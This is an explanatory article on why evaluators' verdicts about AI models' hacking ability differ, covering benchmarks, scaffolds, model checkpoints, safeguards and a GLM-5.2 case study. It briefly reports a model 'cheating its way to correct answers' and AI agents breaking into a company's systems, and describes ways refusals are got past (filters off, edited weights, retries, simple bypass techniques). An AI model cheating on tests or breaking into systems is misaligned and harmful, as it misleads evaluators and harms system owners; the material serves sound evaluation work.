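# Why government and independent evaluators' assessments of AI cyber capability can disagree

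## Who tests AI models for hacking ability, and how a test becomes a verdict

A cyber capability evaluation measures how well an AI model can find weaknesses in software and computer networks and use them to break in. This skill helps defenders repair systems and attackers get into them, so governments, companies and academics all run such tests, often on the same models. Models have improved quickly. In 2024 the best ones could barely complete beginner-level tasks, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. In April 2026 the UK government's testers reported that one model had carried out a simulated attack on a company network from start to finish. Testers' published verdicts sometimes disagree, in large part because turning a model's raw output into a headline about its abilities takes about ten decisions, and two careful testers can make them differently.

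A model reads and writes text in *tokens*, chunks that are typically a short word or part of a longer one. On its own it only produces text, so to attack anything it needs a *scaffold*, a program that passes its commands to a computer, returns the output and lets it continue for many steps. *Elicitation* is everything a tester does to get a model's best performance: the scaffold and its tools, the wording of the instructions, the number of attempts, and the *token budget*, the limit on how much text a model may read and write in one run.

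*Safeguards* are measures that keep a model from helping with harmful requests. Developers train the model to refuse such requests (model-level safeguards) and run classifiers and filters around it (system-level safeguards). With a closed model, only the company running the service can switch the filters off. Safeguards are much weaker for *open-weight* models, whose parameters, or weights, anyone can download and run. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* notes that basic techniques cheaply remove the trained refusals from these models, and that whoever hosts one can disable the filters.

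### The evaluators

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) was founded in November 2023 and describes itself as a directorate of the Department of Science, Innovation and Technology. Its directors in late November 2026 were Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, who signed that month's *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026). AISI builds its own cyber tests and often runs them before a model's release. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that no law compels companies to share models, so this testing depends on the developer's agreement. AISI publishes its results in blog posts and technical papers. It withholds the details of its high-risk tasks to prevent misuse, so outsiders can read its scores but cannot always rerun its tests.

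The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), publishes reports that pair a table of benchmark scores with a plain-language judgement. In December 2025, for example, it published scores for Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese open-weight model, on eight benchmarks, two of which tested cyber skills. CAISI concluded that the model was the most capable yet from a Chinese developer but still behind the leading American models.

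CAISI has since been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. The name is in line with a September executive order, described in TechRadar's *'Yes, we will make that change'* (2026), that tells agencies to write "Super Intelligence" for "Artificial Intelligence". An Associated Press report of 8 November, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), reported that the center had no permanent leader. One director lost the job within days of being hired in April, his replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been filling in. According to two unnamed former officials, the administration recently asked the center's staff to report informally to a White House office. The center has also stopped publishing its research, and Congress began asking why in August. Some work still comes out through partners, such as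 a chemistry benchmark that the company Scale AI developed with the center, covered in FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. But CAISI's July 2026 assessment of the Chinese model GLM-5.2 appears to be among its last public verdicts on a model.

Irregular, formerly Pattern Labs, is a security company that specialises in testing frontier models, the most advanced models of their time. It writes its own offensive-security tasks. Its findings appear in its own publications and in the documents developers release with new models.

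Epoch AI is a research institute that tracks progress across the field of AI. It runs some benchmarks itself, but for cyber capability it mostly combines other people's results from many tests to estimate how a model compares with others.

University groups tend to publish a test's tasks, the code for running them and a first set of scores. Other evaluators then use the test, sometimes in modified form. CAISI, for example, wrote and ran its own implementation of ExploitBench, a test from researchers at Carnegie Mellon University.

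Security firms and individual researchers commonly test a model on real software, or on exercises they know well from their trade, and publish the results in a blog post. Their tests are often smaller and less standardised than a government suite, but closer to a professional's work. Some also help build the official tests. The American firm SpecterOps worked with AISI on its hardest simulated network, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

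### Three kinds of test

The simplest kind of test is the capture-the-flag (CTF) task, which comes from hacking competitions. The tester hides a short string, the flag, on a system with a weakness, and the model passes if it finds the string. For example, the system might be a toy website with a faulty login page, and the flag might be in a file that only the administrator should be able to open. A computer can grade the results, so testers can use many such tasks. CAISI's public set, CTF-Archive, holds 285 difficult ones from a training platform at Arizona State University. AISI sorts its own tasks into four levels, from "technical non-expert" to expert. No model could complete an expert-level task before April 2025, but AISI found that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on that level 73% of the time. Each CTF task tests a specific skill in isolation.

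Exploit-development benchmarks test in depth whether a model can write an exploit, a program that takes advantage of a flaw (a vulnerability) in a particular piece of software. In ExploitBench, the model receives a copy of V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, with a known flaw and the patch that repairs it, and must build the most powerful exploit it can. The benchmark covers 41 recent flaws and uses 16 flags to mark how far the model gets, from reproducing a crash to running code of its own choosing. A model that only crashes the engine earns a few flags. Because the tester provides the flaw, a high score is weak evidence that the model could have found it.

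A cyber range is a simulated network on which a model must carry out a whole attack, step by step. AISI's The Last Ones (TLO) imitates a small, weakly defended company. The attack has 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to full control of the network, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete it. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, doing so in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

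AISI then built harder ranges. It spent five months building Zero Energy, which simulates a company doing sensitive research, with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) reported that the two OpenAI models, among the first it tried on the range, had solved it in every completed run. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* gives the counts as 12 out of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 out of 11 for GPT-6 Astra, which lost a twelfth run to an infrastructure fault. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it.

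### One evaluation from start to finish

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) is a good evaluation to follow because its appendix gives most of the settings. Z.ai, a Beijing company, released GLM-5.2 as an open-weight model on 16 June 2026, and CAISI's report is dated 8 July.

CAISI first had to decide which version of the model to test. It downloaded the weights and ran them on its own cloud servers instead of using Z.ai's online service. It chose a compressed version, which stores each parameter in 8 bits instead of 16, because Z.ai seems to serve that version to users. Compression can reduce a model's ability, and a wrong setting can reduce it more, so CAISI checked its installation by reproducing Z.ai's published scores on two non-cyber benchmarks. With closed models, a government tester may receive a model before the public does, so the version tested may differ from the one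 released. OpenAI has said that AISI tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli*.

For the capability tests, CAISI used versions of three American models (Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5) with the system-level safeguards off, so that refusals would not hide what the models could do. The trained-in refusals stayed active in every model, including GLM-5.2. The public versions of the American models have the system-level safeguards on, so the American scores are for versions that ordinary customers cannot use.

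CAISI tested models on ExploitBench and a subset of CTF-Archive. It used a standard scaffold that comes with Inspect, a package for running evaluations, and tuned it for ExploitBench to closely match the benchmark's public version. Inspect is AISI's software, so the two government bodies share some of their tools even where their conclusions differ.

CAISI then set a budget of one million tokens, by its weighted count, for each CTF task and 300 messages from the model for each ExploitBench task. AISI allowed up to 50 million tokens on its harder CTF tasks and 100 million on its ranges, though the two bodies count tokens differently.

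Once the settings are fixed, evaluators run the model several times and average the results, because it may solve a task on one run and fail it on the next. AISI ran Mythos Preview five times on the CTF tasks and ten times on TLO. CAISI reports the remaining uncertainty as a margin of error on each score.

Evaluators turn the logs into scores. On the CTF tasks, a model either finds the flag or does not, and GLM-5.2 solved 39.3%. On ExploitBench, CAISI counted the share of available flags that a model captured. GLM-5.2 got 21.4%, against 57.2% for Mythos Preview. If all 16 flags are available for each of the 41 flaws, GLM-5.2 captured about 140 of 656 flags. A model that gets a little way into nearly every flaw could score the same 21.4% as one that fully exploits about a fifth of them and fails on the rest, though they would be rather different attackers.

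Combining the scores is hard because tests can rank the same models in opposite orders. In the Kimi K2 Thinking evaluation, Kimi beat OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss 50.5 to 42.2 on one cyber benchmark and lost 40.0 to 49.5 on the other. CAISI handles this with item response theory (IRT), a statistical method that estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty together, on one scale. For GLM-5.2, CAISI also included results from two older cyber benchmarks.

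CAISI then plotted each model's estimated cyber ability against its release date and looked for the American model closest in ability to GLM-5.2. That was Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, so CAISI's headline put the two models roughly level in cyber ability. A reader can conclude that a Chinese open-weight model was about four months behind, but the headline leaves out compression, filters, message limits and partial credit.

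Even a headline number depends on which result is reported. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) put GPT-6.2 Astra's time on Zero Energy at just over five hours. Help Net Security gave a median of 15.4 hours and $168 a run. Both times can be right, and the shorter one presumably comes from a single fast run, but they give readers different impressions of how hard the task was for the model.

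Every one of these steps left CAISI a choice, and the sections that follow take the choices in turn.

### What a success proves, and what a failure proves

When a model solves a task without cheating, the tester learns that it can do that task with the tools and budget it was given, under the conditions of the test. A failure is harder to interpret, because the model may lack the skill or something in the test may have got in its way.

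Mythos Preview failed a second AISI range, Cooling Tower, which focuses on operational technology, the computers that control physical machinery. The model got stuck in the ordinary office-network part of the range, and AISI cautioned that the result does not necessarily show the model is bad at attacking industrial equipment.

The tester's effort also affects the result. In an earlier experiment, AISI spent two weeks improving the scaffold around one leading model, and the model's success rate on a set of cyber tasks rose by nearly 10 percentage points. The improved scaffold also reached a 25% success rate with about 13% of the tokens that an unoptimised one needed. The model itself did not change, so the scaffold had caused some of its earlier failures.

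Chance can also change the verdict. Suppose Mythos Preview's true success rate on TLO is the 30% that AISI observed. A tester who made only three attempts would see no successes about a third of the time (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 0.34), and might well report that the model cannot complete the range. With ten attempts, the chance of seeing no successes falls to about 3%.

Evaluators therefore tend to present their scores as minimums. AISI said the Zero Energy results "should be read as a floor, not a ceiling", as quoted by The Jakarta Post.

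A success shows only what a model can do under the test's conditions. On Zero Energy, the safeguards were off, no human defenders were watching, and one of Windows' built-in protections was off for technical reasons. Mathur reports that a configuration error also let the models start with more access to the internal network than AISI had intended, though without login credentials. Peter Haigh, deputy technology chief at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, warned against reading the result "as proof that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organization today". But he also noted, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. The models did succeed in the test, but judging how far that result applies to a real company requires separate evidence.

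A model's failure is informative when another model has succeeded on the same test. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt at the Zero Energy range, while its two successors solved it in all 23 of their completed runs. The range was solvable, so a broken test is unlikely to explain Sol's failures, although a different scaffold or a larger budget might have helped it. This check isn't available when comparing results from two testers with different setups. If one reports that a model completed an attack and the other reports that it could not, the two results are compatible, and the second tester's setup is the first place to look for an explanation.

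## When two verdicts really conflict: the case of GLM-5.2

GLM-5.2 is useful for comparing evaluators because unusually many tested it soon after Z.ai released it in June 2026. Their verdicts sound very different, though whether they conflict depends on what counts as disagreement. According to Hindustan Times' *Chinese AI company Z.ai targets Anthropic’s Claude Mythos*, GLM-5.2 matched Anthropic's Mythos-class models at cybersecurity tasks. CAISI judged it similar to Opus 4.6, an older and weaker model. *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* (Irregular, 2026) reported that it failed every multi-stage attack in one of Irregular's test suites.

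### Three kinds of disagreement

In a disagreement over *measurement*, two testers give different numbers for what looks like the same quantity. One example comes from CyberGym, a benchmark in which a model must trigger known vulnerabilities in real software. Z.ai published a score of 68.7% for GLM-5.1, the predecessor of GLM-5.2, running inside Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code. The Chinese company Tencent (2026) got 84.0% from the same model by running it inside Atuin, a system in which a managing agent assigns work to specialised ones. The gap is roughly 230 of the benchmark's 1,500 or so tasks. When Tencent switched to GLM-5.2, the score rose to 84.8% (*Xuanwu Atuin AI on CyberGym*, 2026), a gain of only 13 tasks. The system around the model made far more difference than the new model did. In August, Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) gave a score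 of 84.5% for the next model, GLM-5.3, so anyone comparing only the percentages would conclude that Z.ai's models had got slightly worse.

A single evaluator can also get different scores for the same model by changing the prompt. CAISI ran its mathematics benchmarks on GLM-5.2 with a prompt that Z.ai recommends, and noted that scores were 5–10% lower without it.

In a disagreement over *estimates*, testers use different tests to judge the same broad ability and get different rankings. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 roughly between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 in coding. CAISI used its own private benchmark and found GLM-5.2 significantly worse than Opus 4.6, which is older than 4.7 and 4.8. Because the tasks are private, a model is unlikely to have seen the answers in training. Both testers may have scored their tests correctly but disagree about which test better represents "coding".

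In a disagreement over *judgement*, people can accept the same evidence and still differ on how worrying it is. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* describes one about GLM-5.2. The nonprofit SaferAI found that the model was only a little behind GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 on cyber and biology tasks and refused none of the offensive cyber tasks. SaferAI's Henry Papadatos concluded that the industry "shouldn't open-source dangerous capabilities". Clem Delangue runs Hugging Face, a site for sharing open models, which had used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems. He argued that the systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos called this overstated, because a ransomware crew can change tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. Rerunning SaferAI's tests wouldn't settle this, because the two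 men disagree about whether attackers or defenders gain more from a model that anyone can download.

### A test for a real conflict

Two verdicts really conflict if they cannot both be true of the same model. A reader can check this by writing out each verdict in full, with the model version, test, settings and comparison model, and seeing whether they still contradict each other. For example, "GLM-5.1 scores 84.0% on CyberGym" contradicts "GLM-5.1 scores 68.7% on CyberGym", but the contradiction disappears once each sentence also names the system around the model.

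The same check works on refusals. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 refused most malicious cyber requests, while SaferAI found that it refused none. CAISI's requests were 30 single questions with an openly harmful purpose. When CAISI gave the model exploit-development tasks without a stated harmful purpose, it never refused, which matches SaferAI's result. The two findings can both be true, because a model may refuse a crude question and still write the exploit.

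Two testers' scores can differ by chance. CAISI's score of 39.3% for GLM-5.2 on its CTF tasks has a standard error of 2.9 percentage points. If a second tester gave the model the same number of similar tasks and got 45%, the standard error of the difference would be about 4.1 points (√(2.9² + 2.9²)), so luck in the choice of tasks could well explain the 5.7-point gap. A gap of more than about 8 points would be hard to explain by luck.

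Taken too far, though, this test explains away almost every conflict, because two results are usually compatible if each is only a claim about one set of exercises on one occasion. Most readers of an evaluation want to know what the model could do to a real company, so it is worth applying the test to both the results and the general conclusions people draw from them. If one tester concludes that GLM-5.2 is about as good as Opus 4.6 at cyber work in general, and another concludes that GLM-5.2 is clearly better, at least one of them is wrong, even if both scored their own exercises correctly.

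### What each tester found

In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reported two results for GLM-5.2. The first came from 70 narrow tasks that tested skills such as reverse engineering (working out how a program functions without its source code). With five attempts per task and up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex. The three models performed similarly at all four difficulty levels, although only eight tasks were expert-level. They also performed similarly when AISI used its full set of 96 tasks and a limit of 50 million tokens.

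AISI's second result, from its cyber ranges, was less favourable. Over ten runs on the 32-step range The Last Ones, GLM-5.2 got about as far on average as Opus 4.5, a model from November 2025. It kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled. AISI saw broadly the same pattern on its other ranges.

Irregular used three suites of its own. GLM-5.2 did well on Atomic Tasks, a set of short technical problems, and solved three that required several exploitation steps and a new approach after the first one failed. It solved nothing on CyScenarioBench, the suite of multi-stage attacks, though it often completed reconnaissance or an early break-in. It also solved nothing on FrontierCyber, which tests open-ended vulnerability research on real targets. Irregular placed GLM-5.2 in a similar range to GPT-5.2, Opus 4.6 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, but rated it less reliable.

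In *We have Mythos at Home* (2026), the security company Semgrep asked the much narrower question of whether models could find one type of flaw, the insecure direct object reference (IDOR), by reading an application's source code. An application has this flaw if it hands over a record without checking that the person asking is allowed to see it. A user who changes the account number in a request can then read someone else's data.

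Semgrep scored the models by F1, which combines *precision* (the share of reported flaws that are real) and *recall* (the share of real flaws that the model reports):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A model that reports ten flaws, six of them real, in code that contains 20 has a precision of 60% and a recall of 30%, so its F1 is 40%. GLM-5.2 scored an F1 of 39%. Claude Code scored 37% with Opus 4.6 and 28% in a configuration that Semgrep labels "Opus 4.8/4.7". Semgrep's own product, which first finds the relevant parts of the application and then points a model at them, scored 53% with Opus 4.8 and 61% with GPT-5.5.

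Graphistry, another company, tested models on 59 security-investigation tasks. eWeek's *Z.ai’s GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* (2026) reports that GLM-5.2 solved 28, the most of any open-weight model and the same number as some proprietary set-ups. Claude Opus solved 35 inside Graphistry's own tool, Louie.ai. With only 59 tasks, the standard error on GLM-5.2's score is about four tasks, so a tie is weak evidence that two models are equally good.

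The comparison with Opus 4.6 that most favours GLM comes from a single researcher and concerns the older GLM-5.1. *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled* (Lebovic, 2026) tested models on ten penetration-testing scenarios built from vulnerabilities that Lebovic and his colleagues had discovered, including one that let an attacker take over accounts at a major American bank. The models had to find and exploit each flaw. GLM-5.1 outperformed Opus 4.6 but did worse than Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5.

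| Evaluator | Test | Placement of GLM-5.2 | Date (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | 70 narrow tasks | Level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex | July |
| AISI | Cyber ranges | Level with Opus 4.5 | July |
| CAISI | Four cyber benchmarks, combined | Similar to Opus 4.6, below Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 | 8 July |
| Irregular | Short tasks, multi-stage attacks, open-ended research | Similar range to GPT-5.2, Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but less reliable | Undated |
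| Semgrep | Finding one type of flaw in source code | Above Claude Code with Opus 4.6 or Opus 4.8/4.7 | 22 June |
| Graphistry, reported by eWeek | 59 security-investigation tasks | Level with some proprietary set-ups, below Claude Opus in Louie.ai | June |
| SaferAI, reported by The Next Web | Cyber and biology tasks | A little behind GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 | August |
| Lebovic | Ten penetration-testing scenarios | GLM-5.1 only: above Opus 4.6, below Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 | 24 April |

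### Which of these verdicts conflict

The two government bodies and Irregular largely agree. All three named Opus 4.6 as a near match for GLM-5.2, using mostly different tasks. Irregular's placement is the least precise, since it names three models from three companies. The two government bodies differed in emphasis. AISI led with the finding that open models were catching up, whereas CAISI stressed that GLM-5.2 was "still significantly less capable than the strongest closed U.S. models". A reader of only the summaries might think that one government was alarmed and the other reassured, though both placed the model at almost the same level of capability.

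GLM-5.2's zero on CyScenarioBench fits AISI's range result, where the model also started well but failed to finish. The zero looks like an exception because Irregular found that Opus 4.6 did better on that suite. CAISI ran no ranges, so its "similar to Opus 4.6" verdict is best read as a claim about shorter, more self-contained tasks.

AISI's two results therefore differ more than its narrow-task result differs from CAISI's verdict. The same organisation tested the same model, so incentives or access can't explain the difference. AISI treats the ranges as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them. It also cautions that a stalled run isn't enough to tell whether the model lacked the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to keep a long plan going. Irregular favours the second explanation. It found that GLM-5.2's techniques were about as sophisticated as its rivals' and that the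 main gap was in sustaining a long chain of dependent steps.

Semgrep's later *Grounded or Gamed?* (2026) offers some support for this. Semgrep scanned its hardest code repository five times with each model. GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.8 both found about 14% of the 27 real flaws per scan, or roughly four. Opus 4.8 found nearly the same flaws every time, with a stability score of 0.95, whereas GLM-5.2's findings changed from scan to scan, with a score of 0.63. Over all five scans, GLM-5.2 found about six different flaws and Opus 4.8 about four. Someone who can scan repeatedly and check the results might therefore prefer GLM-5.2. Inconsistency is a bigger problem in a long attack. If an attack has 32 steps and any mistake ends it, a model that gets each step right 95% of the time will finish about 19% of its attempts (0.95³² ≈ 0.19), while one that gets each step right 90% of the time will finish about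 3%. Real models can often recover from a mistake, so this overstates the effect, but it shows how two models can perform similarly on short tasks but very differently on a cyber range.

These broad evaluations differ most sharply from the narrow ones. The Axios article *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* reported that Semgrep and Graphistry had found GLM-5.2 "on par with leading U.S. models" at vulnerability discovery and security investigation, but CAISI found it clearly weaker than Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. These findings can both be true because spotting a missing permission check in source code is a different skill from building an exploit or solving a CTF task.

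Semgrep's ranking is also a poor guide to the models themselves. GPT-5.5 came near the bottom of the table with 20% in OpenAI's coding tool, and at the top with 61% inside Semgrep's product. GLM-5.2 and the Claude models ran in different programs too. Semgrep said that the comparison was not like-for-like and that it rested on "one task, one dataset, one run". In August, Semgrep's *GLM-5.3 delivers Opus 4.8-level cybersecurity results at a fraction of the cost* put Z.ai's next model about level with Opus 4.8, although GLM-5.2 had scored 11 points above Opus 4.8 in June. Luck or set-up probably accounted for some of the June lead, though Z.ai's model may have got worse at this task.

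The claim that GLM-5.2 matches Mythos at cybersecurity conflicts with CAISI's results. In CAISI's tests, Mythos Preview beat GLM-5.2 by 26 percentage points on the CTF tasks, or more than six standard errors, and was also well ahead on ExploitBench. Hindustan Times relied on Semgrep for the claim, but Semgrep only mentioned Mythos in its headline and did not test it. SecureWorld's *Alert*, citing Semgrep and The Wall Street Journal, claimed only that the two models were in roughly the same range at detecting vulnerabilities. CAISI's benchmarks mostly test other skills, so they don't refute this narrower claim, but Semgrep's experiment can't support it either.

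Lebovic's result is harder to dismiss. His scenarios required models to exploit flaws as well as find them, and the vulnerabilities were not public, so the models are unlikely to have memorised the answers. If GLM-5.2 is at least as good as its predecessor, it should beat Opus 4.6 on his scenarios too, but the two could still tie on AISI's tasks. AISI also said that its set-up probably slightly underestimates open-weight models, because it made no special effort to get the best out of them, so GLM-5.2 may be slightly better than Opus 4.6 on short tasks. Lebovic did not claim that GLM-5.2 is better at cyber work in general, which would conflict with what AISI and Irregular found on long attacks, and he warned that his scenarios don't represent everything a model can do. Running both models on his ten scenarios with AISI's settings would help, though with so few, one or two results could reverse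 the ranking.

None of these placements applies to GLM-5.3. In October, Pogorelec (2026) reported in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* that Irregular had recorded successes by GLM-5.3 on multi-stage attacks, the kind of test on which GLM-5.2 had solved nothing.

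## Which model was actually tested: versions, safeguards and hosting

Two testers can publish results under the same model name after running different systems, which is harder to spot than a difference between separately named versions such as GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3. Developers keep training a model after they share the first copies, and they switch filters off for some testers but leave them on for everyone else. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model also chooses how to run it. Some of these differences can change a score by more than the gap between rival models' scores.

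### Two versions of Claude Mythos Preview

Developers save copies of a model during training. Each copy is called a *checkpoint*, and a later one can be noticeably better than an earlier one even though both have the same product name.

In the spring of 2026, Anthropic presented Mythos Preview as a leap in hacking ability, and sceptics replied that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did about as well on a range of cyber benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) traced part of the disagreement to differences between versions of the model. Some testers had used an early internal version, whereas on 7 April Anthropic gave a much stronger one to the partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for finding and fixing flaws in important software. On Epoch AI's combined index of cyber benchmarks, the early version scored very close to GPT-5.5 and the April version well above it. The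 sceptics may therefore have been right about the version they were describing. Epoch AI also points out that even the April version and GPT-5.5 were both near the maximum score on many of the benchmarks first used to compare them, so it would have been hard to separate the two models on those benchmarks whichever version was tested.

AISI tested Mythos Preview twice. In the first test, the model completed The Last Ones (TLO) in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May, reported that a newer checkpoint completed the range in 6 of 10 attempts. The newer checkpoint also completed Cooling Tower, a range where the first version had got stuck.

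| Model | The Last Ones | Cooling Tower |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, first AISI test | 3 of 10 | Not completed |
| Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

GPT-5.5 appears equal to Mythos Preview on TLO when compared with the first row, but in the second row Mythos Preview succeeds twice as often as GPT-5.5. With only ten attempts each, luck could account for some of that difference, but the Cooling Tower results show a difference in the same direction.

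Readers have to infer from several sources which checkpoint AISI used in each test. Its first post, published after Anthropic's announcement of 7 April, calls the model only "Mythos Preview". The May post describes that first test as pre-deployment, so AISI ran it on a version from before the launch. For the second test, Epoch AI treats AISI's newer checkpoint as the April version, and The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that it was the one Anthropic rolled out to partners. The first test probably used something like the early version that Epoch AI describes, though AISI doesn't say whether other testers had the same checkpoint. If this reading is right, then for some weeks the British government's public figures understated the capabilities of the model that Anthropic's partners were already using. This wasn't a mistake by AISI, which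 had tested the model it was given before Anthropic launched a better one.

Other published scores mix the versions too. In the data behind its index, Epoch AI attributes Mythos Preview's score on Microsoft's CTI-REALM, a test of writing rules that detect attacks, to the early version. It attributes the model's ExploitBench score to the April version. A reader comparing those scores to see whether the model was better at defence or attack would be comparing two different versions of it. CAISI's July table lists only "Mythos Preview". This is more likely to be the April version, which partners had had for three months by then, but the table doesn't specify.

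Variants also make it harder to tell which model was tested. OpenAI has both GPT-5.5 and a version called GPT-5.5-Cyber. AISI attributes the TLO result to GPT-5.5 in its text, while The Decoder, describing AISI's chart of the same range, labels the line GPT-5.5-Cyber.

It is easier to identify which version of an open-weight model was tested, because the developer publishes a file and can't alter the copies people have already downloaded. Irregular tested the officially released checkpoint of GLM-5.3, as Pogorelec notes, and anyone with enough hardware can run the same one. A tester can repeat an experiment on a closed model only if the developer still offers the same version.

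### How refusals lower a score

CAISI tested closed models' capabilities with the filters off, but most outside evaluators have to use the public service, where the filters are on. The filters can make a closed model look weaker than it is, which makes an open-weight rival look closer to it in capability.

Suppose an outside tester gives a closed model 100 exploit-writing tasks. On one task, the model sends some commands to the test machine and then declines to continue, or a classifier labels the conversation a likely attack and cuts it off. The grading program only checks for a flag, and the run ended without one, so it records a zero, just as it would if the model had made a full attempt and failed. When the tester averages the results, the zeros from refusals are mixed in with the zeros from failed attempts.

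If the model could solve 60 of the 100 tasks, and refusals stop it on 30 of them at random, it will solve about 60% of the remaining 70, or 42. An open-weight model that solves 40 tasks and never refuses then seems to be 2 points behind, when the real difference in skill is 20 points. In general, if a model solves a share *s* of tasks when nothing stops it, and refusals hit a share *r* of tasks at random, then:

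measured score = (1 − *r*) × *s*

Refusals are unlikely to be random, though. A filter may react most to the tasks that look most like real attacks, and these may also be the hardest. The model's score would stay at 60 if it would have failed all 30 blocked tasks anyway, but would fall to 30 if it would have solved them all. The tester sees only the final score and can't tell how much the refusals lowered it.

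Leaving the refused tasks out of the calculation doesn't solve this. If the 30 blocked tasks were all too hard for the model, it would score 60 out of 70, or 86%, which overstates its ability. The tester would at least have to score the rival on the same 70 tasks, and even then would learn nothing about the model's ability on the tasks that the filter classifies as most dangerous.

Refusals affect long attacks more than short tasks because the model can refuse at any step. If each step of a 32-step attack had a 3% chance of a refusal that ended the run, only about 38% of runs would finish (0.97³² ≈ 0.38), even if the model made no technical mistakes.

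Evaluators can get past inconsistent refusals by retrying the task. DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, occasionally refused AISI's narrow tasks, mainly in reverse engineering, so AISI retried the ones it refused a few times. A model that refuses a task one time in five will refuse it three times in a row less than 1% of the time. Retrying doesn't help when safeguards block the same request every time.

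According to The Next Web, Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish its cyber benchmark on the model. This weakens SaferAI's conclusion that GLM-5.2 was only a little behind GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, because there is no ordinary benchmark score for Opus 4.7 to compare with GLM-5.2's. The cyber part of the comparison therefore has to rest mostly on GPT-5.5. The refusals in this case were frequent enough to be obvious. If a model refused only a tenth of the tasks, the evaluator would still get a complete set of results, and readers might not know that refusals had slightly lowered the score.

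Lebovic's benchmark, on which GLM-5.1 outperformed Opus 4.6, is a less clear-cut case. Opus 4.6's subagents, copies of the model that handle parts of a larger job, often refused their tasks. One refusal can leave the rest of the attack without something it needs, such as a working exploit for the first machine. With so few scenarios, a few such refusals could account for GLM-5.1's lead. The result is good evidence that GLM-5.1 was more useful than Opus 4.6 to someone in Lebovic's position, but much weaker evidence that it was more skilled. Rerunning the scenarios on Opus 4.6 with its safeguards off would better test whether GLM-5.1 was more skilled, although refusals that Anthropic trained into Opus 4.6 itself might remain.

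Government tests have this limitation too, since CAISI left the trained-in refusals on and tested no *abliterated* copies, whose weights have been edited to remove refusals. CAISI also doesn't list Opus 4.6, the model in its headline comparison with GLM-5.2, among the three closed models it tested with filters off. If it tested Opus 4.6 with filters on, refusals could have lowered that model's score towards GLM-5.2's. AISI found the two models level on its own narrow tasks, which is some reassurance, but it doesn't state the safeguard setting for Opus 4.6 either.

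### What the model can do and what a user can get

A test with safeguards off measures the capability of the model itself, while a test of the public version measures the capability available to an ordinary customer. In the same report, CAISI ran its capability tests on an unfiltered Opus 4.8 and its safeguard tests on the version that the public can buy, so "Opus 4.8" refers to two different systems in that report.

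For the safeguard tests, CAISI gave each model 10 ExploitBench tasks and counted how many messages it got through, out of a possible 300, before it refused or a filter blocked it. GLM-5.2 never refused. Because CAISI counted messages rather than flags, these results don't show what ExploitBench score an ordinary Opus 4.8 customer would get. Without filters, Opus 4.8 captured 38.1% of the flags and GLM-5.2 captured 21.4%. If safeguards reduced the number of flags Opus 4.8 captured by about 44%, the two would tie (21.4 / 38.1 ≈ 0.56), and if the reduction were larger, GLM-5.2 would be more useful to an attacker. The size of the reduction would depend partly on when the block came, because flags captured before a block still count.

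Mythos Preview had the highest ExploitBench score in CAISI's table, but Anthropic restricted access to roughly 50 companies, according to The Decoder. A criminal without access to one of those companies' accounts could not use the model, whether or not it had filters.

For an open-weight model the two questions have nearly the same answer, because whoever hosts it can leave the filters out. Users may also be able to get past the refusals trained into the model. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, reported that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in most of their simulated tests but failed against Claude models with safeguards on. They work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai, so the comparison with Claude deserves some caution. Pogorelec reports that GLM-5.3 refused none of Irregular's 13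 attack scenarios, even without any special technique, which is at least consistent with their findings.

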